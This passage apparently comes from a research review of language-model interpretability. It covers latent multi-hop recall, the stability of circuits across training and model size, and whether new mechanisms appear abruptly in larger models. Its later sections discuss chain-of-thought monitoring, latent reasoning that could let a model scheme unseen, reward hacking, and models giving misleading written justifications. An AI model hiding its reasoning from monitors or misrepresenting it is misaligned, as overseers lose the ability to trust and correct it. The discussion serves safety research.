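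When the models could write out the arrangement after every swap, the largest ones solved nearly all problems with up to 24 swaps. To check whether they were also working out the answer internally, Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's written solution with a wrong but valid one and let the model continue. The 14-billion-parameter base model continued from the wrong arrangement to the matching wrong answer in 97% of cases, and the post-trained version did so in almost all cases. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases. A hidden calculation that could override the written steps would have caused such corrections.

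The OLMo 2 models give a rough view of the effect of training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 3% on two swaps after 1.9 trillion tokens and 5% after 2.9 trillion. The released version scored 22%, after about 4 trillion tokens and mid-training, a last stage on selected data. Both the amount and the kind of text changed between the last two measurements, so the rise cannot be attributed to either one. The 1-billion-parameter model stayed at or below chance throughout, including in its released form.

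### Scores from newer models

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported much higher scores for newer closed models on his own question set. Without writing out intermediate steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

The 8% score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later 60% score are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different questions and different rules for which answers count. Yang and colleagues measured Sonnet's 8.4% on a set in which almost every bridge is a year. If half the bridges had been years and half countries, and Sonnet's success rate on each kind had stayed the same, it would have scored about 45%. On *Omanic* (2026), another set of multi-hop questions, accuracy on direct answers was about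 60% when every single-hop question had been answered correctly. That is several times higher than Yang and colleagues' result, though they used a similar condition on known facts.

Comparisons within Greenblatt's set are safer because the models faced the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost twice as high as Opus 4 on two-hop questions and almost five times as high on three-hop questions. Adding the third hop reduced Opus 4's accuracy by more than three quarters and Gemini 3 Pro's by less than half. Yang and colleagues had not tested longer chains because two-hop scores were already so low that the models might have answered no three-hop questions correctly.

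Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a newer generation is not always better at two-step recall, even where it is better at most other things. Anthropic does not publish the size or training data of either model, so the reversal could reflect fewer parameters, different training or something else. For the same reason, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 is weak evidence about the effect of size.

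### Growth, jumps and the missing internal evidence

The comparisons that come closest to varying only model size mostly show gradual growth. In the LLaMA-2 models, the first hop strengthened gradually with size while the second stayed level. In Qwen-3, accuracy on two swaps rose across a more than twentyfold range of parameter counts. The clearest candidate for an abrupt change is between 3 and 8 billion parameters in Allen-Zhu's models, where accuracy rose only from guessing to 50%.

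An average over many kinds of question could hide abrupt changes, though. Each kind of bridge could be a separate skill that appears abruptly at its own model size, as in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. Results from the shortcut-free test fit this idea, since the best models did well when the bridge was a country and poorly when it was a year. Testing the idea would require scores for each kind of bridge at many sizes of one model family. The closest existing data come from LLaMA-2, where the number of relation combinations with strong evidence for both hops went from 7 to 3 to 12 when the researchers changed the source. Those counts are too irregular to show skills appearing one after another.

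The largest differences are between closed models of different generations, and they are the hardest to interpret. The apparent jump between three-hop scores of 7% and 34% may exaggerate a modest improvement in each link, because each chain is scored all or nothing. With a few models from two companies, nobody can tell whether the models between them would have intermediate scores.

Accuracy alone also can't show that a higher score comes from a new mechanism. The newer models may run the same two-step circuit more reliably, or retrieve the bridge in an earlier layer. They may also have learned more associations that a filter based on public text fails to catch. Distinguishing these explanations requires access to activations, which outside researchers do not have for closed models.

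Lindsey and colleagues did have that access for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their Dallas circuit is the clearest internal evidence of two-step recall in a closed model. The circuit is hard to connect to the accuracy figures because Haiku was not among the 41 models in the shortcut-free test. That test would also have excluded the Dallas question, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. The circuit covers only bridges that are well-known places, so it does not show what happens inside a model when the bridge is a year, which is where most of the failures occurred.

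## Whether a mechanism stays the same once it has appeared

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas circuit in one model after its training had finished. How far such a finding applies to other models depends on how consistent mechanisms are. A mechanism is stable if a model keeps it through further training. It is universal if it also appears in models of other sizes and families, or in models trained from other random starting values. Either property can occur without the other. Each model may settle early on its own solution and keep it, or every model may develop the same mechanism and later replace it.

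Whether a mechanism stays the same can also depend on the level of detail at which it is described. A common example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

| Level | What has to stay the same | In the example |
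|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The answers | The model writes "Mary" |
| Algorithm | The steps that produce them | Find the repeated name, turn attention away from it, copy the other name |
| Type of component | The kinds of head that carry out the steps | S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "John", and name-mover heads copy "Mary" |
| Exact component | The particular heads | Head 6 in layer 4 copies the name |

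Researchers can only check whether a mechanism keeps exactly the same components within one training run, because head 6 in layer 4 of one model doesn't correspond to any particular head in another. Across models, they can only compare how many components a circuit has and how deep in the network they are.

### Four tasks over 300 billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on stability in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, with 154 checkpoints for each model. They tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in five models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion. The four tasks were IOI, choosing the right pronoun for a named person, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys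 on the cabinet" calls for "are").

To find the circuit at a checkpoint, the researchers scored every connection between components. The score estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried activations from a contrasting prompt, such as one in which Mary gives John the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of connections, up to 5% of the total, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

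Once a model had learned a task, it generally kept the ability. The only marked decline was in the 70-million-parameter model on verb agreement, and the other models all finished at about the same level. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the pace of the 160-million model.

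The types of component appeared on a similar schedule across the Pythia models. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, formed over the same period, though their speed of formation and strength varied more. Tigges and colleagues see this as support for the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues. All Pythia models train on the same text, so the same skills are useful to models of every size.

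The timing is only approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoints between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens and only one every 2.1 billion tokens after that. In the early period, a mechanism could appear almost twice as late in one model as in another and still show up first at the same checkpoint.

### Heads that change while the algorithm persists

Individual attention heads did not keep their roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in the last layer took over from the main successor head, which raises the score of "Wednesday" after "Tuesday". Performance on the tasks remained steady throughout these changes.

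To test whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in the finished 160-million model. Then they went back through the checkpoints and measured, for each step, how much of the work the expected types of head were doing:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that feeds the step}}$$

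The share of the effect that each kind of head accounted for stayed level in all four models tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads swapped roles. It should have dropped if a model had switched to another algorithm. The heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and the heads behind the earlier steps generally accounted for more than 50%.

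This measure would detect the replacement of a mechanism, but it is less sensitive to additions. If the classified heads account for 50% of a step, the other half comes from heads that the researchers could not classify, which may do the same job in an unfamiliar way or do something else. The measure also starts only once all the types of head have appeared, so it cannot reveal an earlier, cruder algorithm.

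The algorithm was much the same across model sizes, with small differences. The 160-million-parameter model relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name, while larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same word. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the correct name, but help in the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name.

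Circuits had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the date task, 0.72 for IOI and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the date task's is significant, though all four are positive. Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models use more heads for the same role instead of giving each head a more specialised one.

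The algorithm does not seem to depend on a particular number of attention heads. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit. For indirect object identification (IOI), this training reduced the circuit to a median of 24 heads, compared with 61 before it at the same accuracy. The smaller circuit left out 9 of the 26 heads in the published map but still covered every stage of the algorithm except the one that attends to the previous token.

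Trends across model sizes can also mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found pairs of circuit measures with a correlation of about −0.9 when models of different sizes were pooled, but an average correlation close to zero within individual models. The pooled correlation therefore reflected differences in model size, not a link between the measures.

Tigges and colleagues traced circuits only in models that are small by present standards. Llama-3.1-70B, which Ma and Rui tested for planning, has 25 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Tigges and colleagues think that trends may well differ on harder tasks, which small models cannot solve and which allow more solutions. Later studies of larger models cover parts of the question, mostly in models that have finished training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistent circuits are within a task, but it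 tests models of at most 4 billion parameters and leaves open whether its results hold for larger ones.

### Attention design and a reported collapse in factual recall

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with other heads. In these models, six or seven heads share each set.

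For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The factual-recall column covers only facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

| Model | IOI | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
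| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model families differ far more than model sizes do, which is the paper's main claim. Part of the gap comes from the unit of counting, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 silences six or seven heads, while one ablation in Pythia silences one. The Pythia counts also depend heavily on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh used all the facts that Pythia 6.9B knew, including harder ones, the count fell from 93 to 4.

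The model families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it.

Venkatesh concludes that Pythia 160M has no measurable induction circuit, because the model predicted the repeated token worse than chance. But the model's best head put 67% of its attention on the correct token. Tigges and colleagues also found induction heads in this model, and all ten of Baherwani and colleagues' runs at that size could complete repeated sequences. The model probably has the mechanism but failed because Venkatesh's prompts were too hard.

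The paper's second claim, which matters more for abruptness, is that factual recall in Qwen2.5 goes through a discrete phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and collapses to a single bottleneck. The evidence is that when Venkatesh removed attention in the first layer, accuracy fell by 36% in the smallest model but by 97% and 93% in the other two. The most important head in the smallest model was in layer 4.

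This is weak evidence for a new mechanism, and the paper is inconsistent about the details. One sentence says the smallest model requires eight ablations, but the table and another sentence in the same paragraph give one for all three sizes. If the table is right, recall already depended on a single head in the smallest model, and only the head's location changed. The paper also attributes the 97% drop to a single shared head in one place and to all the heads of the first layer in another.

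The damage from removing the first layer's attention may also have little to do with facts, because every later layer depends on the first. In the two larger models, the first layer was the critical one for IOI too, which suggests that its attention does some general processing of the input. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no harm, but testing the first-layer removal on an unrelated task would have been a better control. Chance could explain the change, since each size had one training run, and so could depth (24 layers in the smallest model and 28 in the others).

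### Where different families recall facts

A broader comparison does not support attention design as the explanation. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject, then used activation patching to measure how much restoring each activation recovered the correct answer. The strongest effects came mainly from early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers also had strong effects in Qwen models.

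LLaMA 3 also uses grouped-query attention, so that design alone cannot explain the difference between the families. Choe and colleagues compared the number of heads, MLP width and vocabulary size, and none of these explained the difference either. They found that early attention layers were central to recall in most of the Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they did not describe the smallest as different. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found the strongest attention effect in the fourth layer, whereas Venkatesh had found a bottleneck in the first.

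The location found also depends on the method. When Choe and colleagues cut off the most influential attention layer in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the recovery of the answer shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential MLP layer. Attention mattered clearly only when they blocked its output across five consecutive layers. They suspect that information takes other routes when one attention layer is missing.

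The study also includes models that the company DeepSeek made by training Qwen and LLaMA models further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Those models generally recalled facts in the same places as the models they started from, though one 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. Further training therefore seems to change the site of factual recall less than the choice of model family does.

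### A second mechanism for learning from examples

A behaviour can stay the same while the mechanism behind it changes. Given ten examples such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", a language model can work out that it should answer with opposites, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues attributed most in-context learning to induction heads. Later work found another kind of attention head, the function-vector head, which produces a compact vector that represents the task. When researchers add this vector to a model's activations, the model performs the task without any examples.

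Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer taught the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the rise in probability of the correct answer $y$:

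$$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

The top 2% of heads by this score and the top 2% by induction score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models no head was in both groups. But the two scores were correlated, so when Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads of one kind, they left out any that were also top heads of the other kind.

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference widened with model size, and Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of universality. The comparison in the smallest model involves few heads, since 2% of its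 48 heads is a single head.

Smaller models also have both types of head, however. Induction scores were similar at every size. Function-vector scores showed no clear trend. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. Larger models seem to rely more on a mechanism that most smaller ones also have.

The two studies also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss late in a text with the loss near its beginning. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. So their results overturn only the extension of the earlier finding to learning from examples, not the finding about loss itself.

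In Pythia, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads after about 16,000, or 34 billion. Function-vector scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

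Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for why induction scores fall in some function-vector heads. Induction may be an early form of the function-vector mechanism, and a head may stop using it once the better version works. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with other functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. They favour the first explanation because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance. However, they ran that test on fully trained models, so it does not show what happened inside the heads that changed. The first explanation also does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

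### In-context learning that fades

A model can lose a mechanism with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a model could either work out the answer from the examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or recall it from its parameters. In-context learning emerged first, but recall later replaced it while the training loss kept falling. This often happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

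*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied how a later strategy replaces in-context learning. The later strategy was a hybrid that uses item-label pairs stored in the parameters but picks among the labels in the prompt, much like the middle stage that Minegishi and colleagues found. The two strategies competed but also helped each other develop. Which one won depended on the data, and in-context learning persisted when the item in question exactly matched one of the examples in the prompt.

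These results show that a mechanism is not always permanent once it has formed, but they apply only partly to language models. In the artificial data, an item can keep the same label throughout training, so a model eventually benefits from memorising the pairs. In ordinary text, new names and combinations keep appearing, and no model can store them all in advance. Consistent with this, Yin and Steinhardt found that accuracy on tasks taught by examples kept rising throughout Pythia's training, although induction scores levelled off or declined slightly.

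### Two algorithms for one sum

Small networks offer the clearest test of whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm, because researchers can describe the whole computation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks on addition that wraps around at 59. The networks place each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$.

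An earlier study had found that such networks add the angles, as on a clock face. They can do this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Zhong and colleagues found a second method, which they call Pizza. It adds the two points instead of the angles, and the sum lies in a direction that identifies the answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa + \cos wb\\ \sin wa + \sin wb\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos (w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin (w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

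The two methods give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes Pizza unreliable for some pairs. On a twelve-hour dial, the signal for the right answer is only 26% as strong for 10 + 3 as for 5 + 5. For 1 + 7 the factor is zero, because the two points are opposite each other and cancel out. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of $w$. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

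Networks with ordinary attention learned Clock, while those with constant attention weights learned Pizza. In one of the constant-attention networks, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, they found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Width is part of model size, so the algorithm can change abruptly as networks get wider, even if their behaviour stays the same.

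Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this distinction, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock form does not arise naturally in practice. They analysed groups of neurons together instead of one by one, and included trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc, which matches the Pizza method of adding points. The result was different for a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its activations formed the surface of a ring.

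*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. Clock and Pizza networks differ in detail, but in both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at a fixed spacing, for example about four apart, and the groups together single out one number.

These differences in detail still affect the outputs. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in the Pizza network, but much less in the Clock network. Two networks that share a general strategy can therefore still fail on different inputs. The dispute is mostly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

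### What the evidence supports at each level

| Level | Through further training | Across sizes and families |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Mostly kept in Pythia on simple tasks; lost in some small networks on artificial data | Much the same above 70 million parameters in Pythia on simple tasks |
| Algorithm | Kept for IOI up to 2.8 billion parameters | Similar for IOI within Pythia; learning from examples shifts towards function vectors |
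| Type of component | Mostly kept, though some induction heads become function-vector heads | Similar within Pythia; the site of factual recall differs between families |
| Exact component | Often changes | Not comparable, but larger models generally use more heads |

The evidence that mechanisms stay the same is strongest for behaviour and for types of component within one model family. The same types also recur when only the random seed changes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every run of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

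The evidence that algorithms stay the same in language models comes mostly from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one model family. IOI is also easy, and there are probably few good ways to solve it. None of these studies followed a planning circuit or a two-hop circuit through training, and the planning site differs between similarly sized models from different families.

Mechanisms are also harder to match when they are described in finer detail, even within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that in Gemma-2-2B, circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were far more consistent across examples of a task than circuits of features. Feature circuits were in turn more consistent than circuits of single neurons on five of six tasks. Transcoder circuits from two models of different sizes may therefore look different even if both models carry out the same steps.

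## Whether a late-arriving mechanism breaks continuity

If a mechanism appears only above some model size, no study of smaller models can find it, so findings from small models would be a weaker guide to large ones. How much weaker depends on what has to carry over from one size to the next.

### Behaviour, mechanisms and tools

As language models grow, their behaviour, their mechanisms and the tools for studying them can each be continuous, even when one of the others is not. Behaviour is continuous if scores on a task change only a little from one size to the next. Mechanisms are continuous if a larger model uses the same ones as a smaller model, perhaps at different strengths, and no new ones. Tools are continuous if a method that gives a correct picture of a small model also does so for a large one.

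Behaviour can stay the same while the mechanism changes. When Zhong and colleagues varied the width and attention strength of small networks, the method of addition the networks learned switched sharply, though both methods give correct sums. By contrast, when networks train on modular arithmetic, their circuit grows steadily before accuracy jumps.

Different tools can give different results even when the mechanism cannot have changed. Jacopin used two different transcoders to steer Qwen3-0.6B towards a new rhyme word. The word reached a probability of 0.9% with one and about 0.00015% with the other, some 6,000 times less. The model was the same, so the gap came from the transcoders and the features he injected.

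A tool can also keep working while the mechanism changes. Ma and Rui ran the same patching test on every Gemma-3 model and found a planning site at the line break only in the largest. Such a change does little harm, because researchers learn of it as soon as they run the test. A new mechanism is troubling when scores still change smoothly as models grow and the tools don't detect it.

A missing mechanism sometimes does affect a model's loss. Scaling laws are smooth curves that predict loss from a model's size, data and computing power, and one-layer models do not follow the same laws as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that this is because one-layer models lack induction heads.

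### The argument for a break

The worry about late mechanisms rests on four premises:

1. Some mechanism is wholly absent from models below a certain size.
2. Developers cross that size in one step, and nobody studies a model in between.
3. The mechanism changes something that safety checks rely on, such as the visibility of a model's reasoning in the steps it writes out.
4. Checks developed on smaller models miss the mechanism.

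If all four conditions hold, safety lessons from smaller models fail for the larger one wherever they depend on the mechanism. Nobody would expect the mechanism, because smaller models lack it and it appears in a single step. It would matter because it affects safety checks, and nobody would notice it afterwards because those checks fail. Lessons that don't depend on the mechanism would still apply. For example, what researchers know about how models copy repeated text would still be true of a model that had gained long-range planning.

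Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if behaviour changes discontinuously from one scale to the next, researchers and society will find it harder to prepare for future problems. Their example of a dangerous behaviour that could arrive abruptly was reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure it is trained on. Hanna and Ameisen connect internal mechanisms to visible reasoning, warning that latent planning could let a model scheme, meaning work towards secret goals, without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. Surveys of the field also raise doubts about the tools for studying these mechanisms; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, lists the failure of circuit analysis to scale to the largest models among the field's core challenges.

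### Whether smaller models have nothing like it

Only induction heads are completely absent below a clear threshold, and that threshold lies between one layer and two, far below any model in use today. Olsson and colleagues found no further break above it. Their measurements looked similar in small models without MLPs, small models with them, and models of up to 13 billion parameters. They still advise caution about extrapolating across many orders of magnitude, because large models behave very differently from small ones in many other cases.

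Smaller models can have weaker forms of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word in Qwen-3 models that usually failed to write "an", and they call these mechanisms nascent. The line-break site in Gemma-3-27B seems to appear more abruptly within the Gemma-3 series, but the smaller Gemma-2-9B can also use that position.

Two-hop recall may also have a counterpart in a smaller model. Hanna and Ameisen write that the circuits for multi-hop reasoning that earlier work traced in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model. But they mention the resemblance only in passing and don't report the swaps between places that made the Dallas result convincing, so it is only suggestive.

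The main objection to the argument is that these partly formed versions could give warning of the full mechanism. In the Qwen-3 series, the warning would have come at 4 billion parameters, and the model wrote "an" reliably at 14 billion. Hanna and Ameisen also found that forward planning improves with size before backward planning does. Someone who saw a model commit to a later word could therefore expect larger models to start preparing for that word.

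However, a partial mechanism gives warning only if someone recognises it. Before anyone had traced the larger models, a few "accountant" features in a model that still wrote "a" instead of "an" might have looked like noise. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes the internal change it found in larger models as the discovery of structure that was latent at smaller scale, and such structure is much easier to identify afterwards than in advance. A warning on one task may also be little help in predicting others, because models seem to learn planning piece by piece. Success with articles does not show when they will start planning in couplets.

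If smaller models do have a weaker version of the mechanism, then it is not new in larger models. Researchers can then learn from small models what to look for, but not how strong it will become. A developer who relied on the finding that models rarely plan more than a few words ahead would still face the risk that it might not hold for larger models.

### Sizes that developers skip

Public model families have gaps between sizes. The Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested go from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion, almost a ninefold increase. *The Geometry of Thought* also compares models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, on legal reasoning. It reports that the larger model's activations occupied 45% fewer dimensions and were ten times less tangled, and it likens the change to a phase transition in physics. With no models measured in between, the same figures would also fit an even change over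 the whole range.

A larger model's circuit is harder to predict from a much smaller model's, even when no new mechanism appears between them. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method that makes such predictions without a separate search in the larger model. The method was partly successful across two model families and six tasks. It worked best over small increases in size within a family, especially from 1 to 3 billion parameters in Llama-3, and less well over larger increases and in Qwen-2.5.

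Developers can miss the arrival of a new mechanism even though they have access to intermediate models. They train small models to fit the scaling laws that predict how a large one will perform, but fitting those laws requires only the loss, which a rarely useful mechanism barely changes. A large model also passes through weaker versions of itself during training, but checkpoints help only if developers save them at the right time.

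The mechanism may also depend on how a model is trained rather than on its size. Reinforcement learning, for example, may reward planning more than pretraining does. If planning comes from that training, studying intermediate sizes without it would miss the mechanism at every size, while a small model trained with it might plan, just as the small chess network learned to look ahead.

When researchers study the intermediate sizes, a late-arriving mechanism only means that they have to update their findings as models grow. Findings from one size still apply to neighbouring sizes but become less reliable over several increases in size.

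### Reasoning that safety monitors cannot see

The third premise matters most for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of misbehaviour. According to *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), this method depends on why the model writes out its reasoning. A model may do so because it cannot do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. In the second case, training could teach it to hide or skip the steps, and the monitor would lose its evidence. A model capable of latent multi-hop reasoning can combine facts internally, so it does not need to write the steps.

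Much of the current evidence is reassuring. *The Depth Ceiling* reports a persistent limit on the strategies that models can discover without writing anything down, and interprets it as a safety margin for monitoring. Xin found that the models tested could not track four box swaps without writing them out, and that larger models follow their written steps more closely than smaller ones, with or without post-training. This suggests that written reasoning has become more informative as models have grown.

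However, the margin can shrink, and it covers only long chains of reasoning. Newer closed models answer many more three-hop questions without written steps than their predecessors did. A model that follows its written steps on a hard problem may not need them on an easy one. If a model can make a two-step inference internally, that inference may never appear in its text, and nobody has established how many hidden steps a model would need to do something harmful.

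Written reasoning can also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer that a person had suggested and presented the result as an ordinary calculation. Maar and colleagues describe a broader pattern, found in 2023 research, in which models often wrote explanations justifying a wrong answer that the prompt had nudged them towards. They point out that such a model must already represent the suggested answer before it starts to explain, so they count the behaviour as forward planning of the answer and backward planning of the steps that lead to it.

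This pattern comes closer to meeting all four premises than rhyming does. It affects a check that developers use, and researchers could not study it in small open models, since Hanna and Ameisen say that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks this complex. But the 2023 researchers found it with a simple behavioural check, by changing prompts and reading the answers.

Rhyme planning matters little to safety checks. No monitor depends on whether a model stores a rhyme at the line break or at the last word before it, and couplets are useful to study mainly because their goal is easy to identify. Induction heads do not hide reasoning either, but Olsson and colleagues raise the concern that, because in-context learning lets a model's behaviour change during use without further training, tests on short prompts may not show how the model acts after a long one. They also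 mention the fear that a model could develop its own optimiser within in-context learning, though they saw no evidence of one.

A new mechanism can appear in larger models without affecting safety checks. It still breaks continuity scientifically, because descriptions of small models are then incomplete for large ones, but it doesn't invalidate any conclusions about safety.

### Checks that miss the mechanism

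Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in every Gemma-3 model, including those that patching showed did not use this information. A probe developed on the smaller models would have missed the appearance of the planning site, because its result would have been positive both before and after. It would also be a poor early warning, since it would have given false positives in Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which did not use the information it detected.

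Ma and Rui suggest how information about the rhyme could reach the line break without having any effect there. If a model attends strongly from the line break to the rhyme word, the activation at the line break will contain the rhyme whether or not later computation uses it.

Patching, which researchers had already used on much smaller models, did find the site. It needed only a few pairs of prompts and no additional training, so this case contradicts the premise for checks that intervene in the model. The premise may still hold for goals that are harder to specify. Patching a rhyme requires a second prompt with a different rhyme, which is easy to write, but there may be no such contrasting prompt for a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen discuss models whose goal shapes many decisions without ever producing a single token that reveals it. They propose tracing circuits back from a broader action,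 such as a refusal or a suggestion, and add that there has been little work on this.

The computation required is another obstacle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* notes that the work of patching grows with the square of the number of components. Searching every pair of attention heads would mean testing about 500,000 pairs in a model with 1,000 heads and about 50 million in a model with 10,000. Open transcoders for large models are also scarce, so some tools don't yet work on those models. Hanna and Ameisen say that open circuit studies above 8 billion parameters are still rare.

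Transcoders can mislead on small models as well. Across Jacopin's tests, the steering effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude and depended more on the transcoder than on the model. He remarks that studies using different sets of transcoders would have correctly called the effect marginal in one case and dramatic in another. An earlier analysis built on his code had reported active rhyme features at the final position, but the activations were exactly zero when he read them from the point in the network where the transcoder had been trained. Errors like these make any comparison of model sizes doubtful if each size has its own transcoder, as in the comparison of small open models with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

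Two findings suggest that analysis tools may carry over to larger models better than the argument assumes. Venkatesh linked the spread of circuits to attention design more than to size, although many researchers expect larger models to spread each computation over more components and so to resist ablation. Venkatesh also found that the leading heads stayed the same on easy and hard inputs in the Qwen2.5 models but changed in the Pythia models. If that is right, a change of architecture could disrupt a tool more than growth does. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* reports that the circuit it predicted from a small model was sometimes more faithful to the larger model than a circuit found by searching the larger model directly.

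If the checks do catch the mechanism, only the list of findings from smaller models is out of date. The methods still work, but developers have to rerun them on the large model instead of assuming the old results hold.

### How researchers interpret their own results

Maar and colleagues make the clearest case for continuity, since they treat the differences in planning position between models as details of one general mechanism. They still think planning may have critical safety consequences in some domains, because it is pervasive, especially in larger and more capable models.

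Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they emphasise that the abilities improve with scale. They draw the modest safety conclusion that these abilities "merit monitoring as models grow". Ma and Rui come closest to describing a break inside the model. They call the formation of a planning site a distinct emergent phenomenon and reject the idea that it follows automatically from stronger rhyme information. However, Maar and colleagues leave open whether the line-break site causes the stronger planning in the models that have it.

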